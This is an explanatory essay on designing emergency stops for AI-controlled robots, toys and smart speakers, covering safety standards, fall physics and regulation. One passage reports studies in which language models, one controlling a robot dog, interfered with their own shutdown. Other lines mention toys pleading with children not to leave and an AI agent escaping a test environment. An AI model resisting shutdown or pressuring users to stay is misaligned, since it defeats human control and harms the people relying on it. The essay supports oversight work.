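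A stop button's everyday reliability is a poor guide to how it will perform in an emergency. Suppose a robot's software is frozen for one minute in every 10,000. A button that depends on the software works 99.99% of the time, but if frozen software causes half of the robot's emergencies, the button fails in half of them.

Adding more buttons doesn't help if the same program reads them all. Suppose a device has two shutdown channels, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dead on a given day. If the channels fail independently, both are dead one day in a million. If one failure in fifty disables both, both are dead about one day in 50,000. If a crash of one shared program causes every failure, both are dead one day in 1,000, so the second channel adds nothing. Engineers call the loss of both channels to a single fault a common cause failure. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance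 levels for safety controls, requires designers of two-channel circuits to score how well they guard against it, for example by keeping the cables apart and using different technology in each channel.

A manufacturer would find it hard to prove that even a good AI would hardly ever fail. Under ISO 13849-1, a control's performance level depends on the structure of its circuit, how long its parts last, how many dangerous faults it detects and how well it resists common cause failures. Engineers can measure how long relays last by running many of them until they fail.

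Software doesn't wear out, so a fault is usually present in every copy from the first day and appears only when a particular input triggers it. ISO 13849-1 therefore regulates how people write safety software instead of assigning it a failure rate. They have to specify what each function must do, keep the structure simple, test the code against the specification and control later changes. An engineer can check a short stop routine this way, but nobody can yet check the billions of learned numbers behind a language model's behaviour line by line against a specification.

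Testing might fill the gap, but it takes a very long time. If a system has run for T hours without a dangerous failure, and failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

λ ≈ 3/T

Performance level c, the minimum for an emergency stop, allows at most three dangerous failures per million hours. Demonstrating that takes a million hours without a failure, or about 114 years for one robot. A thousand robots could collect those hours in six weeks. But the result would apply to real homes only if the robots encountered the same range of dangers, rooms and people during the test. An update to the model could also make the result out of date.

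Standards bodies already recognise the alternative of letting AI run the machine while something simpler keeps it safe. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. Designers can put AI inside a safety function, use AI to help design one, or use a non-AI safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls. An independent stop belongs to the third group.

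TS 22440 succeeds a technical report, which could describe methods but not set requirements. As a technical specification, it can do both. ISO/IEC plans three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements and became a registered project in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, the guidance, again includes the use of "conventional technology" to keep an AI system safe. The comment period on a committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC also plans to cover how security threats affect safety. This matters for a stop control because an intruder who takes over the assistant also takes over any button that works through it.

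Some language models, including one controlling a robot dog, interfered with a software shutdown in tests reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) and Palisade Research's *Technical Report*. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than any drive for self-preservation. A participant in a short research course at BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated the test on one model. The model interfered in about 15% of runs under the original instructions, but in none of 100 runs once the instructions clearly put shutdown first.

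The argument for an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI holds whichever side is right. Families often give unclear instructions, and a person caught in a robot's grip can't stop to reword one. A switch in the power supply line works whether the robot keeps going because the model misinterpreted the instruction, because it prioritized its task over the instruction, or because the processor froze.

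### Does the separate path have to be a switch?

A stop can be separate from the AI and still use software. A small controller running a few hundred lines of fixed code can detect the button press, brake the joints and then cut power to the motors. For a robot that falls over without power, this is better than a switch that only cuts power. Cars already use dedicated controllers to fire airbags, and ISO 13849-1 allows programmable electronics in safety controls. A standard that required a purely mechanical switch would rule out some of the best designs.

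The controller needs its own processor and memory, though. Running the stop routine as a separate program on the main processor is not enough, because the routine fails if that chip does. The motors also have to stop if the controller's power supply fails. The AI must not be able to rewrite the controller's code or change its settings. If updates arrive through the main computer, the controller itself has to verify that they are genuine.

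Many devices have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the device or cuts its power if the main computer stops sending a regular signal. A watchdog catches a frozen computer, but it won't stop one that is still running normally while pushing a robot's arm into someone.

Switches fail too, but their wear is easier to predict. For a part that wears out with use, ISO 13849-1 estimates the average time to a dangerous failure as

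MTTF_D = B10_D / (0.1 × n)

B10_D is the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously, and n is the number of operations a year. If B10_D is 100,000 and a family presses the button once a week, the result is about 19,000 years, so wear from pressing is negligible. No button will last that long, because spilled juice or a fall downstairs will ruin it much sooner, and the formula doesn't account for either.

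Software faults are worse than physical ones in one respect, because many devices can develop them at once. A bad update can disable the soft button on every robot of the same model overnight without changing how the buttons feel, whereas juice in a switch disables the stop on only one robot.

A more serious limitation is that a switch on the device doesn't help someone across the room. As in the kitchen example, someone 3 metres from the button needs either a very slow robot or another way to stop it.

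### Spoken, app and wireless stops

A spoken stop command could help someone whose arms the robot has pinned. But the recogniser has to recognise the command from a screaming adult or a three-year-old, perhaps in a noisy room. Testing it is also slow, because it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. If a recogniser responds correctly to all 1,000 test shouts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. That figure applies only to shouts like the ones tested, and laboratory volunteers are unlikely to sound as frightened as someone being hurt.

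A spoken stop command is more dependable if it bypasses the language model. A small separate chip can detect the word "stop" and signal the safety controller directly. The chip still uses learned software, so its reliability is hard to prove, but it keeps working if the assistant crashes. Speech from a television will sometimes trigger it. These false triggers are a minor nuisance if the robot stops gently, but they are a good reason not to let the same chip restart the robot.

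An app is useful to someone in another room or away from home, such as a parent who wants to end a toy's conversation from downstairs. But it is a poor emergency control, because unlocking a phone takes time and the command tends to pass through the device's main software, and often through the manufacturer's servers.

A wireless handset with a single stop button is much better. Its receiver can feed the safety controller directly, without involving the assistant. The robot can also stop whenever it loses the radio signal, as the rescue robot described earlier does. At home this would be annoying, because the robot would stop whenever the handset's battery ran out. A manufacturer might then let the robot carry on without a signal, but a handset that had failed would no longer stop it. It would be better to let the robot work without a signal only at speeds and forces low enough to be safe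 without the stop button.

All three are worth adding to a button on the device, but none is a good replacement for it. Suppose people can reach the robot's button in time in 60% of emergencies, and a spoken stop works in 80%. If the two fail independently, at least one works in 92% of emergencies, because both fail in 8% (0.4 × 0.2). Replacing the button with the spoken stop would lower the figure to 80%. If the spoken stop depends on the assistant, it never works when the assistant has crashed, while an independent button still works 60% of the time.

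Someone who can't move their arms may be unable to press the button on the robot, and might rely instead on a spoken stop or a wireless switch pressed with the head. Both should signal the safety controller directly rather than through the assistant, because this person has no other way to stop the robot if the assistant fails.

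## When cutting the power creates a new danger

A hard switch in the motors' supply line stops a walking robot even if its software has crashed. But a robot that has to balance needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power may make it fall on the person who pressed the switch.

### Why a balancing robot falls

An object stands without help as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by a string pulled tight around all the points where the object touches the floor. A table's support polygon is nearly as large as its top. A two-legged robot's support polygon covers its feet and the gap between them, and shrinks to the sole of one foot when the robot lifts the other.

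While the robot stands, its motors hold its hips, knees and ankles at the right angles, because its weight would otherwise fold its legs. The controller also uses the motors to make constant small corrections, shifting the robot's weight back when sensors detect that it is starting to lean.

When a legged robot loses power, its motors can no longer support its joints or correct its balance. If the joints turn freely, the knees and hips fold and the robot slumps. If the joints lock, the robot keeps its pose but can't correct a lean, so gravity pulls it further over.

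A walking robot is even less stable. For part of each step, its centre of mass is ahead of the foot it is standing on, and it stays up only because the other foot lands in time. Without power, that foot doesn't land where it should, and the robot falls forwards, possibly onto someone it was approaching.

### How hard the robot hits

A study group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, spent 18 months on what humanoid robots need from safety standards. Its report, by Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, draws on data about more than 160 models. The average one is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres on the way to the floor, the energy of the fall is

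E = m × g × h = 66 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules

The falling robot lands with 520 joules of energy, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from just over 5 metres. The floor and the robot's own body absorb some of that, so a person underneath wouldn't take all of it. But the robot keeps pressing down after it lands, and Prather and Keller warn that it could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person. All but two of the models they looked at have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

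A robot with locked joints topples much like a falling pole. If its mass is spread evenly along its height L, its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second

or 25 kilometres per hour. In the same simple model, a robot that starts with a lean of 2 degrees takes about 1.5 seconds to hit the floor. Half of that time passes before the lean reaches 10 degrees, so someone who notices only then has about three-quarters of a second to get clear. The older reader in the kitchen example needed 0.65 seconds just to notice a movement and press a button already in the hand.

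A toppling robot can hit anything within its own height. The robot in the kitchen example stopped 14 centimetres from the person, which passed the test for speed, but it could still fall on them if its power then went off. Prather and Keller sketch a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed and direction, but few kitchens have that much room.

Small robots are much less dangerous when they fall. A robot half as tall with the same proportions weighs an eighth as much and falls half as far, so it lands with a sixteenth of the energy, or about 32 joules. A plain power cut may be acceptable for a robot that size, especially if it has a soft shell.

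### Why the red button doesn't simply carry over

Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE group and works for the standards organisation ASTM International, ranks stability as the top safety concern with humanoids in his slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. According to the group's report, existing rules don't deal with it because nearly all published robot standards were written for machines that are bolted down or stand on a stable base. A conventional way to make a factory arm safe is to brake every joint and switch off the power, but Prather and Keller argue that designers of humanoids have to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

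The usual rule that stopping must not create new hazards is harder to follow with walking robots. A robot stopped in mid-step might have to put a foot out or swing an arm to stay upright, and could hit someone in doing so. Banning all such movements would make the robot fall more often. A standard therefore has to state which movements are acceptable during a stop, and these may differ between a warehouse and a nursery.

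It is also hard to prove that a balancing robot's stop is reliable. Performance levels are based on dangerous failures per hour, which suits a relay that either opens or doesn't. But a robot in full working order can still lose its balance if the floor is wet or somebody bumps into it. Prather and Keller therefore favour measuring how often the robot succeeds in set tests, including some that deliberately knock it off balance. They concede that nobody could test every combination of task, floor and disturbance.

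Nathan Bivans, a US expert who advises ISO's robotics committee, reaches a similar view in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Bivans writes that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may make matters worse because the robot can no longer catch itself, and would rather have the robot slow down or change course early so that it seldom needs a full stop. Bivans is also chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems. The proposal relies on wireless links and a site-wide controller that few homes would have, though the point about falling does not depend on them.

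### The case for keeping a full power cut

A robot can sit down gently only if its motors, sensors and balance software still work, and a fault in one of them may have caused the emergency. The argument for an independent shutdown path therefore applies here too. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. One kick is over before anyone can reach a button, but a robot with a faulty controller might keep kicking. Cutting its power would then be less dangerous, even though it would fall, because it could otherwise keep thrashing until its battery ran out.

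The search for a perfect stop could also become an excuse for having none. At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, complained that the industry lacked even the "easy big red button" to stop a robot (Tech Briefs, 2025).

Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a controlled stop works in a share q of emergencies and then hurts nobody, while a fall injures someone 20% of the time. When a controlled stop fails, someone is injured during the seconds spent waiting for it 30% of the time, and in every such failure the robot then loses power and falls.

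Cutting the power at once injures someone in 20% of emergencies. If a controlled stop is tried first and fails, the chance of escaping both dangers is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so someone is injured in 44% of those cases. Trying the controlled stop first therefore injures someone in (1 − q) × 44% of emergencies, where q is the chance that it works. If it works 95% of the time, that is 2.2%, far better than an immediate cut. The two policies are equally safe when q is about 55%, and below that the immediate cut is safer.

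The choice between a controlled stop and a power cut depends on what causes emergencies. A working robot that is about to step on a sleeping cat should make a controlled stop, but a robot whose balance software has crashed can't. Home humanoids are too new for accident records to show which kind of emergency is more common. In either case, there is reason to include a power cut in the shutdown sequence, because a robot whose controlled stop fails would otherwise keep moving.

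### What standards committees have decided

ISO 25785-1 will be the first ISO safety standard for robots that have to balance. It is meant to fill a gap in existing standards, according to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the page where the British standards body BSI invited comments on the proposal. The standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

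The draft ISO standard applies to two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO gives consumer and household robots as examples of what the standard excludes, so it will not apply to a humanoid robot in someone's home even after it is published.

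By June 2026 the project had reached stage 30.20, when committee members comment on a draft. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in 2028. It says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. ISO's public summary contains no requirements for stopping, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the standard will require a controlled stop, a power cut or both.

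*prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), a project record from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, links the standard's planned European edition to the EU Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally cites the finished edition, manufacturers that comply with it could gain a presumption of conformity with the regulation.

For homes, the more relevant document is the revision of ISO 13482, which was in the approval phase as a final draft in June 2026. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots affect each other. A robot's fall is partly such a hazard, because a frightened person may grab the robot or step into its path.

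China is moving quickly but has not settled the matter either. Early in the year, Robot Today judged in *Standards and Regulations* (2026) that China's national system of humanoid standards, HEIS 2026, had already overtaken the ISO project. In August, the Chinese industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the ministry announced plans for mandatory standards on humanoids' electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The comment period, from 3 to 9 December, concerns only whether to start the projects. Rules on stopping would fit best in the mechanical or electrical standard, and neither exists yet.

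The ethics standard would require a different off switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode with a single click. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, quotes the ministry's concern about "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds". This switch can leave the motors running, so it can't make the robot fall, but it also wouldn't help someone caught in the robot's grip.

### Ways to stop without a dangerous fall

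Prather and Keller give an example scale for how robots behave after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, the robot loses power. At level 1, brakes absorb its movement. At level 2, it curls up regardless of its surroundings, and at level 3, it looks at its surroundings and plans a way to a safe state. A level 4 robot always moves so that a sudden failure would not endanger anyone, for example by keeping a pose from which it would fall away from people.

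The scale rates each robot by its best possible behaviour, but a buyer may care more about its worst. A robot could earn level 3 when its cameras and planning software are working and still drop to level 0 when that software crashes, which is when the family most needs the stop to work.

Having a robot kneel before its power is cut is a category 1 stop. The small humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested took up to a second to reach a balanced standstill, and kneeling might take two or three seconds more. If the main battery failed, a small reserve battery could power the movement, provided it could deliver enough current. A robot that draws 500 watts for three seconds uses 1,500 joules, or about 0.4 watt-hours.

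The software is harder, because the few hundred lines of fixed code that can brake an arm may not be enough to keep a robot balanced while it kneels. Prather and Keller note that balance controllers use increasingly complex algorithms, some learned from data. A manufacturer can run the balance controller on separate hardware so that the stop doesn't depend on the assistant, but the controller may still be hard to verify. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found growing work on control systems that cope with hardware failures and falls, but the use of up-to-date safety standards lagged behind.

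**Standing still with limited force.** The robot puts both feet down and stops. Its joints push only hard enough to hold it up, and they give way when someone pushes the robot. This works on stairs or in a narrow passage where it has no room to kneel. But it depends on the battery, sensors and balance software the whole time, and under ISO 13850 a stop that leaves the motors powered doesn't count as an emergency stop. It is more useful as an automatic response when someone comes close, or as a short pause before kneeling.

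**Brakes that hold without power** have a spring that clamps them shut when the current stops. While current flows, an electromagnet holds them open. They need no software and can hold indefinitely. They work well for keeping a raised arm from dropping, and they can keep a four-legged robot standing if its feet are far enough apart. A two-legged robot, however, goes rigid and topples when they lock its joints.

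*Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that the California company Satyress uses fail-safe brakes and pin locks on a large four-legged rescue robot, and tells people which air tanks to pierce to stop it. If the joints lock while someone is caught between them, a bystander can't push the limbs apart.

The stop circuit can connect each motor's wires together instead of locking the joints. A turning motor then generates a current that resists the movement, so the legs fold slowly instead of giving way. This braking works without software or a battery. It makes a slump gentler but can't control where the robot lands or keep it from tipping over.

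In a controlled stop with a time limit, one press starts a separate timer and signals the software to lower the robot gently to its knees. When the time runs out, the timer's circuit cuts the motor power, even if the software has done nothing and the robot is still standing. Factory motor drives already offer this function under the name "safe stop 1".

The time limit must be long enough for the robot to finish crouching before the power goes off, but a longer limit lets the robot travel further if the software has crashed. With a three-second limit, a robot walking at 0.4 metres per second covers another 1.2 metres. A simple speed sensor can reduce that distance by triggering the cut early if the robot isn't slowing down half a second after the press.

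The keyless-ignition cases show that frightened people press a button repeatedly. If the first press started a gentle stop and the second cut the power, they would cut the power almost at once and bring the robot down beside them. A separate control for the immediate cut, away from the main button, avoids this.

| Method | What must keep working | For how long | Does it depend on software? |
|---|---|---|---|
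| Kneel, then cut power | Leg motors, sensors, balance control, a battery | About 2 to 4 seconds | Yes, until the robot is down |
| Stand with limited force | The same parts | As long as the robot stands | Yes, throughout |
| Spring brakes | Springs and brake surfaces | Indefinitely | No, but a two-legged robot may topple |
| Motor wires connected together | The motors and the stop circuit | Until the robot has settled | No, but the robot still goes down |
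| Controlled stop with a time limit | The parts for kneeling, plus a separate timer and cut-off | Until the time limit | Only for a gentle landing |

For a full-sized home humanoid, the controlled stop with a time limit is the best of these, with brakes or motors that resist movement to soften the fall if the robot fails to kneel. A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it keeps the robot upright when the power goes off, although the arms may still need something to hold them.

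### Start with the safe state

Designers of other devices face the same choice. A car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour takes about 11 seconds to stop under moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared. The steering and brakes have to work throughout, and for longer if the driver must first cross a lane to reach the hard shoulder. Once the car has stopped somewhere safe, the driver can turn everything off.

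For a ventilator that breathes for a patient, the safe state is to keep running until staff have another way to ventilate the patient, such as a bag that they squeeze by hand. A large red button that cut its power would be a hazard, so designers make the ventilator difficult to switch off by accident. They also give it a backup battery and alarms.

A talking toy is safe as soon as its power goes off, so a controlled shutdown would only add delay.

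These cases support defining a device's safe state before choosing its shutdown control. If the device is safe as soon as it loses power, a hard switch is enough. If it needs power for a few seconds to become safe, it needs a controlled stop followed by a power cut. If someone's life depends on the device staying on, the control has to transfer the device's job to something else before cutting the power.

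One robot may need different safe states at different moments. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed. If a robot lost power while holding someone half-upright, the person could be hurt, and even kneeling could hurt them. The robot would have to lower the person first or hold still until help came. A designer can't list every task a general-purpose robot might do, but a few questions cover most of them, such as whether the robot is standing, whether it is carrying something dangerous and whether a person is relying on it for support. A robot shouldn't do a task at home if there is no safe way to stop it during that task.

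### What robot makers state about their stop controls

1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for homes. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000 and first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States. The specifications on 1X's order page, *NEO*, list voice and a mobile app as controls. They also list the battery, cameras, loudspeakers and several safety features, but they don't mention an emergency stop button or describe what the robot does when it loses power.

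The safety features of 1X's humanoid, NEO, mostly reduce the harm that contact can do. NEO is about 168 centimetres tall but weighs 30 kilograms, so a fall of 0.8 metres would release about 235 joules, less than half the figure for the average humanoid. It also has a soft polymer body and covered joints. 1X gives a score below 250 on the head injury criterion, which is calculated from how sharply a head accelerates in an impact, but doesn't say in the specifications whether the impact was a fall, a blow from an arm or something else.

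The joints are also 95% "backdrivable", meaning that an outside force can turn them easily. That should help a person push a limb away after a power cut, but it also suggests that the legs would fold under the robot's weight. A light, soft robot that slumps is less dangerous than a heavy, rigid one that topples, but a buyer still needs to know whether NEO sits down or collapses when somebody stops it. The specifications don't include this information.

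Other robot makers are more explicit. In one manual, the Chinese company AgiBot identifies an emergency stop button on the remote control and tells users to learn where it is and how to use it. A visitor without the remote can't use that button, and ISO 13850 requires at least one permanently available stop on the machine itself.

Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean company, makes the RB-Y1, a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. *E‑Stop Basics*, its guide to the robot, describes a stop button and a remote stop, both of which cut the power, and advises users to keep the stop within reach during first tests. The company's manual for the RBQ, a four-legged robot, warns that the emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors without locking the legs. The robot can then keep sliding or rolling on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor, so Rainbow Robotics tells users to check the floor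 and the robot's posture before they approach, and to approach only from a safe direction.

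## When the AI is running somewhere else

A hard switch cuts power to everything inside the device, but the language model often runs in a data centre. A smart speaker may contain little more than a microphone, a loudspeaker, a network connection and a small processor that detects the wake word. Switching it off ends the conversation, but anything the assistant has already started elsewhere can continue.

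### Following one order

Suppose a seven-year-old asks the kitchen speaker to order the biggest box of building bricks. The details differ between products, but the request usually takes the same route.

The speaker detects the wake word and starts sending sound to the provider's servers, often while the child is still talking. Software there turns the sound into text. The language model interprets the text as a purchase and sends an order to a shop's computer, using the address and card saved on the account. The shop accepts the order and charges the card. The server then sends back a sentence for the speaker to play, and may keep the recording. A warehouse packs the box, and a courier brings it the next day.

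What a parent achieves by unplugging the speaker depends on the moment.

| When the power goes off | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wake word | All listening by this speaker | The assistant on other devices |
| While the child is talking | The rest of the request | Whatever the server does with the first half |
| While the model is working | The spoken reply | The order |
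| After the shop has accepted | The spoken confirmation | Payment, packing and delivery |
| The next day | New recordings | The stored recording and the courier |

If the child talks for three seconds and the servers take two more to place the order, unplugging the speaker after five seconds won't stop it.

Cutting the device's power in the middle of a request can make things worse. If a child says "Order the big box. No, cancel that" and the power goes off between the two sentences, the server receives only the order. A safely designed server would discard any request that breaks off without the usual end signal.

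If the speaker loses power while the model is working, the family won't hear the confirmation and can't tell whether the order went through. A badly designed speaker might also resend the request when it restarts, and the family would get two boxes. Programmers prevent duplicate orders by giving each request its own number, so that the shop's computer can recognise a repeat.

### What else the switch leaves running

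Some tasks no longer need the smart speaker once it has passed on the instruction. If a family has asked the assistant to turn on a heater at six every morning, the schedule may be stored on the provider's server, which sends the command directly to the heater. An assistant told to watch flight prices and book below a certain fare can work for weeks without the device that took the instruction. Someone who unplugs that device may reasonably believe they have cancelled the task, even though it can continue.

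The assistant also belongs to an account rather than to one device. If a household has speakers in the kitchen and bedroom and an app on a phone, unplugging the kitchen speaker still leaves two ways to reach the same assistant.

Unplugging the router cuts off every device on the home Wi-Fi from its remote model, and a toy that depends on one soon stops talking. But phones switch to the mobile network, tasks on the server continue, and a robot that controls its legs with its own computer keeps walking. A device may also store recordings and upload them when the connection returns. If the family can only cancel an order from a tablet on the same Wi-Fi, unplugging the router also prevents them from cancelling it.

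### The time test when nothing moves

Comparing response time plus stopping time with the available time also works for harm that does not involve motion, but the result depends on whether the harm builds up gradually or happens all at once.

The harm from speech builds up as a device talks. Suppose a toy takes 30 seconds to recite ten places to find knives, and a parent needs 12 seconds to reach the switch. The child hears four of the places instead of ten, and would hear only three if the switch were three seconds closer. Recording is similar, because stopping it halfway through a conversation about money protects the second half. But a card's PIN takes only about two seconds to say, so the device could record all of it before anyone reaches the switch.

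An order takes effect all at once. If the shop accepts it two seconds after the child stops talking, a parent who needs 12 seconds is 10 seconds late. Making the button easier to reach won't make up those 10 seconds, because the parent first has to hear the exchange and realise that the speaker has acted on what the child said. Once the shop has accepted the order, cutting the speaker's power doesn't cancel it, just as it doesn't recall a message that the assistant has sent to a neighbour.

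A delay before the assistant acts gives people time to stop it that they would otherwise lack. Suppose the server holds every order for 60 seconds and announces it on the account holder's phone. A parent who takes 12 seconds to react and another 15 to find the phone and cancel has 33 seconds to spare. This adds one minute to a delivery that takes a day. The same delay would be very frustrating on a light switch, and it would be dangerous on a call to the emergency services.

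Pulling the plug could also cancel the order, as most people expect it to, if the server were designed that way. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests building a "keep-alive signal" into data-centre chips, so that a chip stops working unless a message arrives every minute. In a household version, the server would complete a pending order only if the speaker stayed connected throughout the 60-second delay.

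Network faults would cancel a few orders that the family wanted. If the connection fails for one minute at a random time each day, the fault overlaps an order's one-minute delay whenever it begins within a particular two-minute window. That window is 2 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so about one order in 720 would be cancelled. This is a minor drawback for shopping, but the rule would be a bad one for a frail person's heating schedule, which ought to survive a power cut.

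An assistant can ask "Are you sure?" before placing an order, because it is safe to do nothing until someone answers, but it should never ask this after a stop command. If a seven-year-old placed the order, a "yes" from the same child adds little protection, so the question should go to the account holder's phone or require a code. Assistants also have to ask sparingly. If a family answers 20 such questions a day and only one a month concerns a real mistake, that is one in 600, and people will soon say yes without listening.

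The family can reverse some actions without having to react quickly. They can cancel the order before the warehouse packs it, or send the box back. Some messaging services let the sender delete a message, but the neighbour may already have read it. A provider can delete a recording from its own servers but not a copy that somebody else has made. Delay and confirmation therefore matter most for actions that are hard to reverse. They are far more important for sending a photograph to everyone in the address book than for ordering bricks.

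### China's convenient-exit rule

A fast way to end a conversation with an AI is still valuable, and China now requires one for some services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with four other departments. The measures cover AI services that imitate a human personality and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction.

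According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 19 of the Chinese measures requires providers to offer a convenient way to leave, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a typed keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly stop the service and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A toy that pleads with a child to stay, as two of the toys in PIRG's 2025 tests sometimes did, would break this rule if the measures covered it.

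The article sets no time limit, as City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text shows, and it doesn't mention a physical control. All the exits it lists depend on software, so they can fail if the software does. It doesn't cover orders or messages already under way. But it applies to the company whose servers provide the service, which a switch on the toy can't affect, and it prohibits that company from designing a conversation that is hard to leave.

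Another article requires providers to let users delete past conversations, which turning off the device does not do.

The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education if these involve no continuing emotional interaction. They would probably cover a plush companion but not a speaker that sets timers and reads the weather. The authorities can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for refusing to correct a violation or committing a serious one, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. They can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which a large company would probably fear more than these small fines.

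### American toy bills

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), a US state bill, has detailed design requirements for AI toys. It does not require an off switch, but two of its requirements come close.

Under the bill, the toy must have an easy way for parents to give and revoke consent, and revoking it must disable the AI features and data collection. This would be a strong control for a parent who has decided against the toy, but it is a poor one in an emergency because a babysitter or grandparent can't revoke the parent's consent, and the bill doesn't specify how quickly the toy must respond.

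The bill also requires an automatic "safe mode", which can shut the toy down, reset it, lock it or redirect the conversation. The toy must enter this mode when it receives a potentially harmful, unknown or prohibited input. A child's innocent question may not trigger it, even if the toy gives a dangerous answer. The bill deals with answers separately, through content filters, which proved unreliable in PIRG's tests.

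The bill would let parents delete their children's data and would limit storage to 12 months without renewed consent. Violations could cost a manufacturer up to $50,000 each and lead to a compulsory recall. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the Maryland General Assembly's status page, updated the day before, listed no action after a hearing scheduled for 3 March.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is unlikely to fill the gap. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) reports that the commission told three senators in February that it had no authority to evaluate psychological harm.

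Other lawmakers have preferred to ban sales, which spares them from deciding what an off control should do. On 10 September, California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026), which suspends sales of chatbot toys in the state. Senator Steve Padilla's office describes the bill as hitting "the pause button" while the state works out better protections. Congressman Blake Moore's office announced a federal bill that would ban the manufacture, import and sale of such toys (*Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, 2026).

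California also enacted a chatbot law on 10 September that sets time limits for minors. It requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). A time limit can end a conversation that a child can't bring themselves to leave, but it doesn't prevent a harmful answer in the first minute.

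### Who can switch off what

The user's switch is one of several ways to stop a remotely hosted assistant. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes shutdown at different levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to its software and network connections. Each level has an owner who is technically able to shut the AI down, and who may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. Shutdown at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a data centre's operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

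The table applies that idea to the kitchen speaker.

| Where the stop happens | Who can do it | What it ends | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | Anyone beside it | Listening and talking there | Anyone else using that speaker |
| The home network | The family or the internet company | Remote assistants on the home Wi-Fi | Everyone using the Wi-Fi |
| The account | The account holder or provider | New tasks, and pending ones if the service cancels them | The rest of the household |
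| The model | The company that runs it | Every answer from that model | Every product that uses it |
| The data centre | Its operator | Everything running there | Unrelated customers |

The parent in the kitchen needs both the speaker's switch, to stop the talking, and the account, where they can still cancel the order. Many products put these two controls in different places, and a visitor can use only the switch.

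Stopping an AI away from the device takes longer to arrange. As Feldgoise and colleagues explain, someone has to find out where an incident is coming from, choose the least disruptive way to stop it, contact whoever controls that mechanism and check that it worked. That process suits an AI agent that has escaped from a test environment and is attacking other companies' computers, but it is too slow for a person whose fingers are in a robot's hand.

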